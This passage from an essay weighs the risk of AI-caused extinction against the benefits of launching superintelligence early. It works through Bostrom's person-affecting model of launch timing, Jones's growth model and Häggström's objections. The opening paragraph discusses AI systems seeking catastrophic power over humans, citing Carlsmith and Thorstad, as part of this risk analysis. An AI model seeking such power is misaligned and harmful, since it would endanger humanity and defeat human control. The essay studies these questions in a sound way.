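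I think this is a good criticism of the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely, because an argument can fail even if its conclusion is true. Thorstad also asks his opponents to show that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power, whereas Carlsmith's fourth step requires only that some would. If developers released 1,000 systems and each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of seeking such power, the chance that at least one did so would be about 9.5 per cent. That system would still have to defeat humans and perhaps the other 999. Thorstad's paper also doesn't address people who misuse AI.

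### The case for hurrying

People who warn of extinction from AI see the risk as a reason to slow down, but during a delay people will die whom a successful superintelligence might have saved. In his 2003 paper on astronomical waste, Bostrom asked what follows if only existing people count. If none of them will live to see humanity settle space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, or 240 billion years in total for the six billion people then alive. He thought this would be a great disaster, but comparable in size to poverty, hunger and disease.

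The answer changes if some people now alive could live long enough to benefit. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent, because technological forecasts are so unreliable. He also saw no reason to assume that extra centuries of healthy life lose value as extra money does for someone already rich. If they keep their value, even a 1 per cent chance of them could be worth a great deal. He therefore thought that someone concerned with people now alive would have to balance safety against speed.

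His 2026 working paper puts numbers on that choice. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everybody at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

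(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching is better than never launching if

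*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If life would be twice as good afterwards, the limit of 33 per cent rises to 67 per cent.

### How long to wait

Few people face a choice between launching today and never launching. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall as researchers make AI safer, while people keep dying at the old rate. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*) after *t* years, and the expected years of life left to a person today are

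(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) ÷ *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) ÷ *m*₁

The first part is the time the person expects to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest if the launch comes as soon as the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*). This table applies the formula to several cases:

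| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months | Wait 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 1.7 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years | Wait 1.9 years |
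| Risk at which to launch | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

The best wait before launch is short when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done, but it can also be short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. So in the model, launching immediately is best at a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone if that risk falls by only 1 per cent of its level each year.

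The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes a constant death rate that leaves people 40 years on average, which is 2.5 per cent a year, or about 205 million deaths. In reality about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76 per cent of the population. At that rate, the 9.4-year wait in the table becomes about 20 years. The right answer for this case is between the two, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

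Discounting future years of life usually lengthens the wait, since most of the benefit of success is centuries away. At 3 per cent a year, it also lowers the 97 per cent limit for launching now rather than never to about 44 per cent. But if life after a successful launch would be much better, discounting can shorten the wait, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. Both effects appear if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year:

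| Discount rate | Life after success | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As good as now | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% | As good as now | 11.3 years | 15% |
| None | Twice as good | 9.2 years | 19% |
| 3% | Twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |

Bostrom also allows for people who would refuse a coin flip between dying and doubling the time they have left. Their caution lengthens the wait, but not dramatically.

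He then drops the assumption that safety improves steadily. Before anyone has built human-level AI, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with safety research, so he expects rapid progress for weeks or months, good progress for about another year, and then a slowdown. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best time for a pause, usually of a few months or years, is after developers have built the system but before they deploy it widely, and in some cases he finds it worth speeding up development to reach that point sooner.

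Using safety tests to decide when to launch can work better than setting a fixed date, because developers can launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This helps only if they are willing to act on the results. Bostrom also warns that a pause could backfire by coming too early, pushing the work into secret or military programmes, requiring oppressive enforcement, or becoming permanent. He thinks a company that uses its lead for extra safety work avoids many of these problems, but he puts current leads at only a few months. "Pacing the Frontier" calls for tools that would let governments arrange a longer pause, which is compatible with his advice on timing, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's ban.

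### Growth as the reward

In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a different benefit, faster economic growth. As Bostrom summarises the model, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has the same chance of causing extinction every year. The planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

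Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. Suppose also that a year of life is worth six times a person's current annual consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the planner should run the AI for 40 years. People would be about 55 times richer if they survived, but would have faced a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent.

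The planner accepts much more risk if the AI also lowers ordinary death rates through better medicine, because people who are already rich gain little from more consumption but may still want to live longer.

### What the total view recommends

Bostrom's 2003 calculation for the total view, on which one percentage point of safety can be worth a delay of over ten million years, favours waiting instead. In the case where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, on the total view it would be best to wait about 170 years, by which time the risk would be about one in 100 million and everyone now alive would be dead. This assumes that a good future would last a billion years and that nothing else threatened it.

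Other dangers shorten this wait. If they add a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and superintelligence would end them, the best wait is about 38 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1 per cent. The wait is still four times as long as the 9.4 years in the person-affecting model, and at the death rate Bostrom assumes, more than 60 per cent of the people now alive would die before the launch. Both views favour some delay in this case, but only the person-affecting view justifies a 19 per cent chance of extinction to save those people.

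People can also care about both those now alive and later generations. In the same model, people with a modest concern for later generations, enough to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect them, would wait almost 20 years before launching. The risk at launch would then be about 6 per cent, two-thirds lower than if they had no such concern.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

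Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, was shocked by the paper. He complains that Bostrom, whose earlier work made future generations central, now leaves them out and postpones the impersonal analysis to a later paper. Bostrom says in the paper that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy. In an online discussion, he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, though it might be part of a more plausible view. Häggström thinks such caveats let Bostrom argue for haste without taking responsibility for it.

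One can reasonably work out what a widely held view implies without accepting it, as Bostrom had done for the total view. But a reader who remembers only the surgery comparison could easily miss how much the argument depends on leaving out future people.

The model may also be wrong about what living people want. Häggström says most people would find it crazy to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. They want their children to have good lives and the world to go on after them. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people who would delay AI for their grandchildren's sake are offset by young people who would hurry it for their grandparents'. But his argument covers only people who already exist, and leaves out the wish for there to be people later on, which Scheffler thinks gives many present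 lives much of their value.

Bostrom replied to similar critics that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but people can spend little on later generations and still care a great deal whether those generations exist.

A patient can also refuse surgery, whereas nobody could refuse the launch of a superintelligence that might kill everyone, and Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring every person to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the support of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority could still impose the risk on the minority, but a company that launched without asking would impose it on everyone. Waiting would also harm people who will die before a cure arrives. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an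 early launch and the least to lose.

They would gain only if they received the treatment. The figure of 1,400 years assumes that everybody does. If only one person in 100 did and the rest kept their 40 years, average life expectancy would rise to 53.6 years, and the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97 to about 25 per cent. Any risk would leave the other 99 worse off. Bostrom's formula also treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with long lives for the survivors. Almost nobody would kill most of humanity to give the rest another 1,400 years, which suggests that adding up years of life leaves out something important.

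Other critics point out that the model treats death as the worst outcome. If a few people used superintelligence to dominate everyone else for centuries, a longer life could be worse than a short one, but the formula would still count the extra years as a benefit.

The longevity figures are also uncertain. Nobody knows whether or how soon superintelligence would cure ageing, and medicine might make progress without it. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing would justify a much longer wait, and he models a sudden fall in death rates but doesn't estimate how likely one is. If ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years, the highest risk worth taking to launch now rather than never would fall from 97 to 86 per cent. If medicine alone raised it to 1,400 years, launching would add nothing to anyone's life expectancy, and no risk would be worth taking for that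 purpose.
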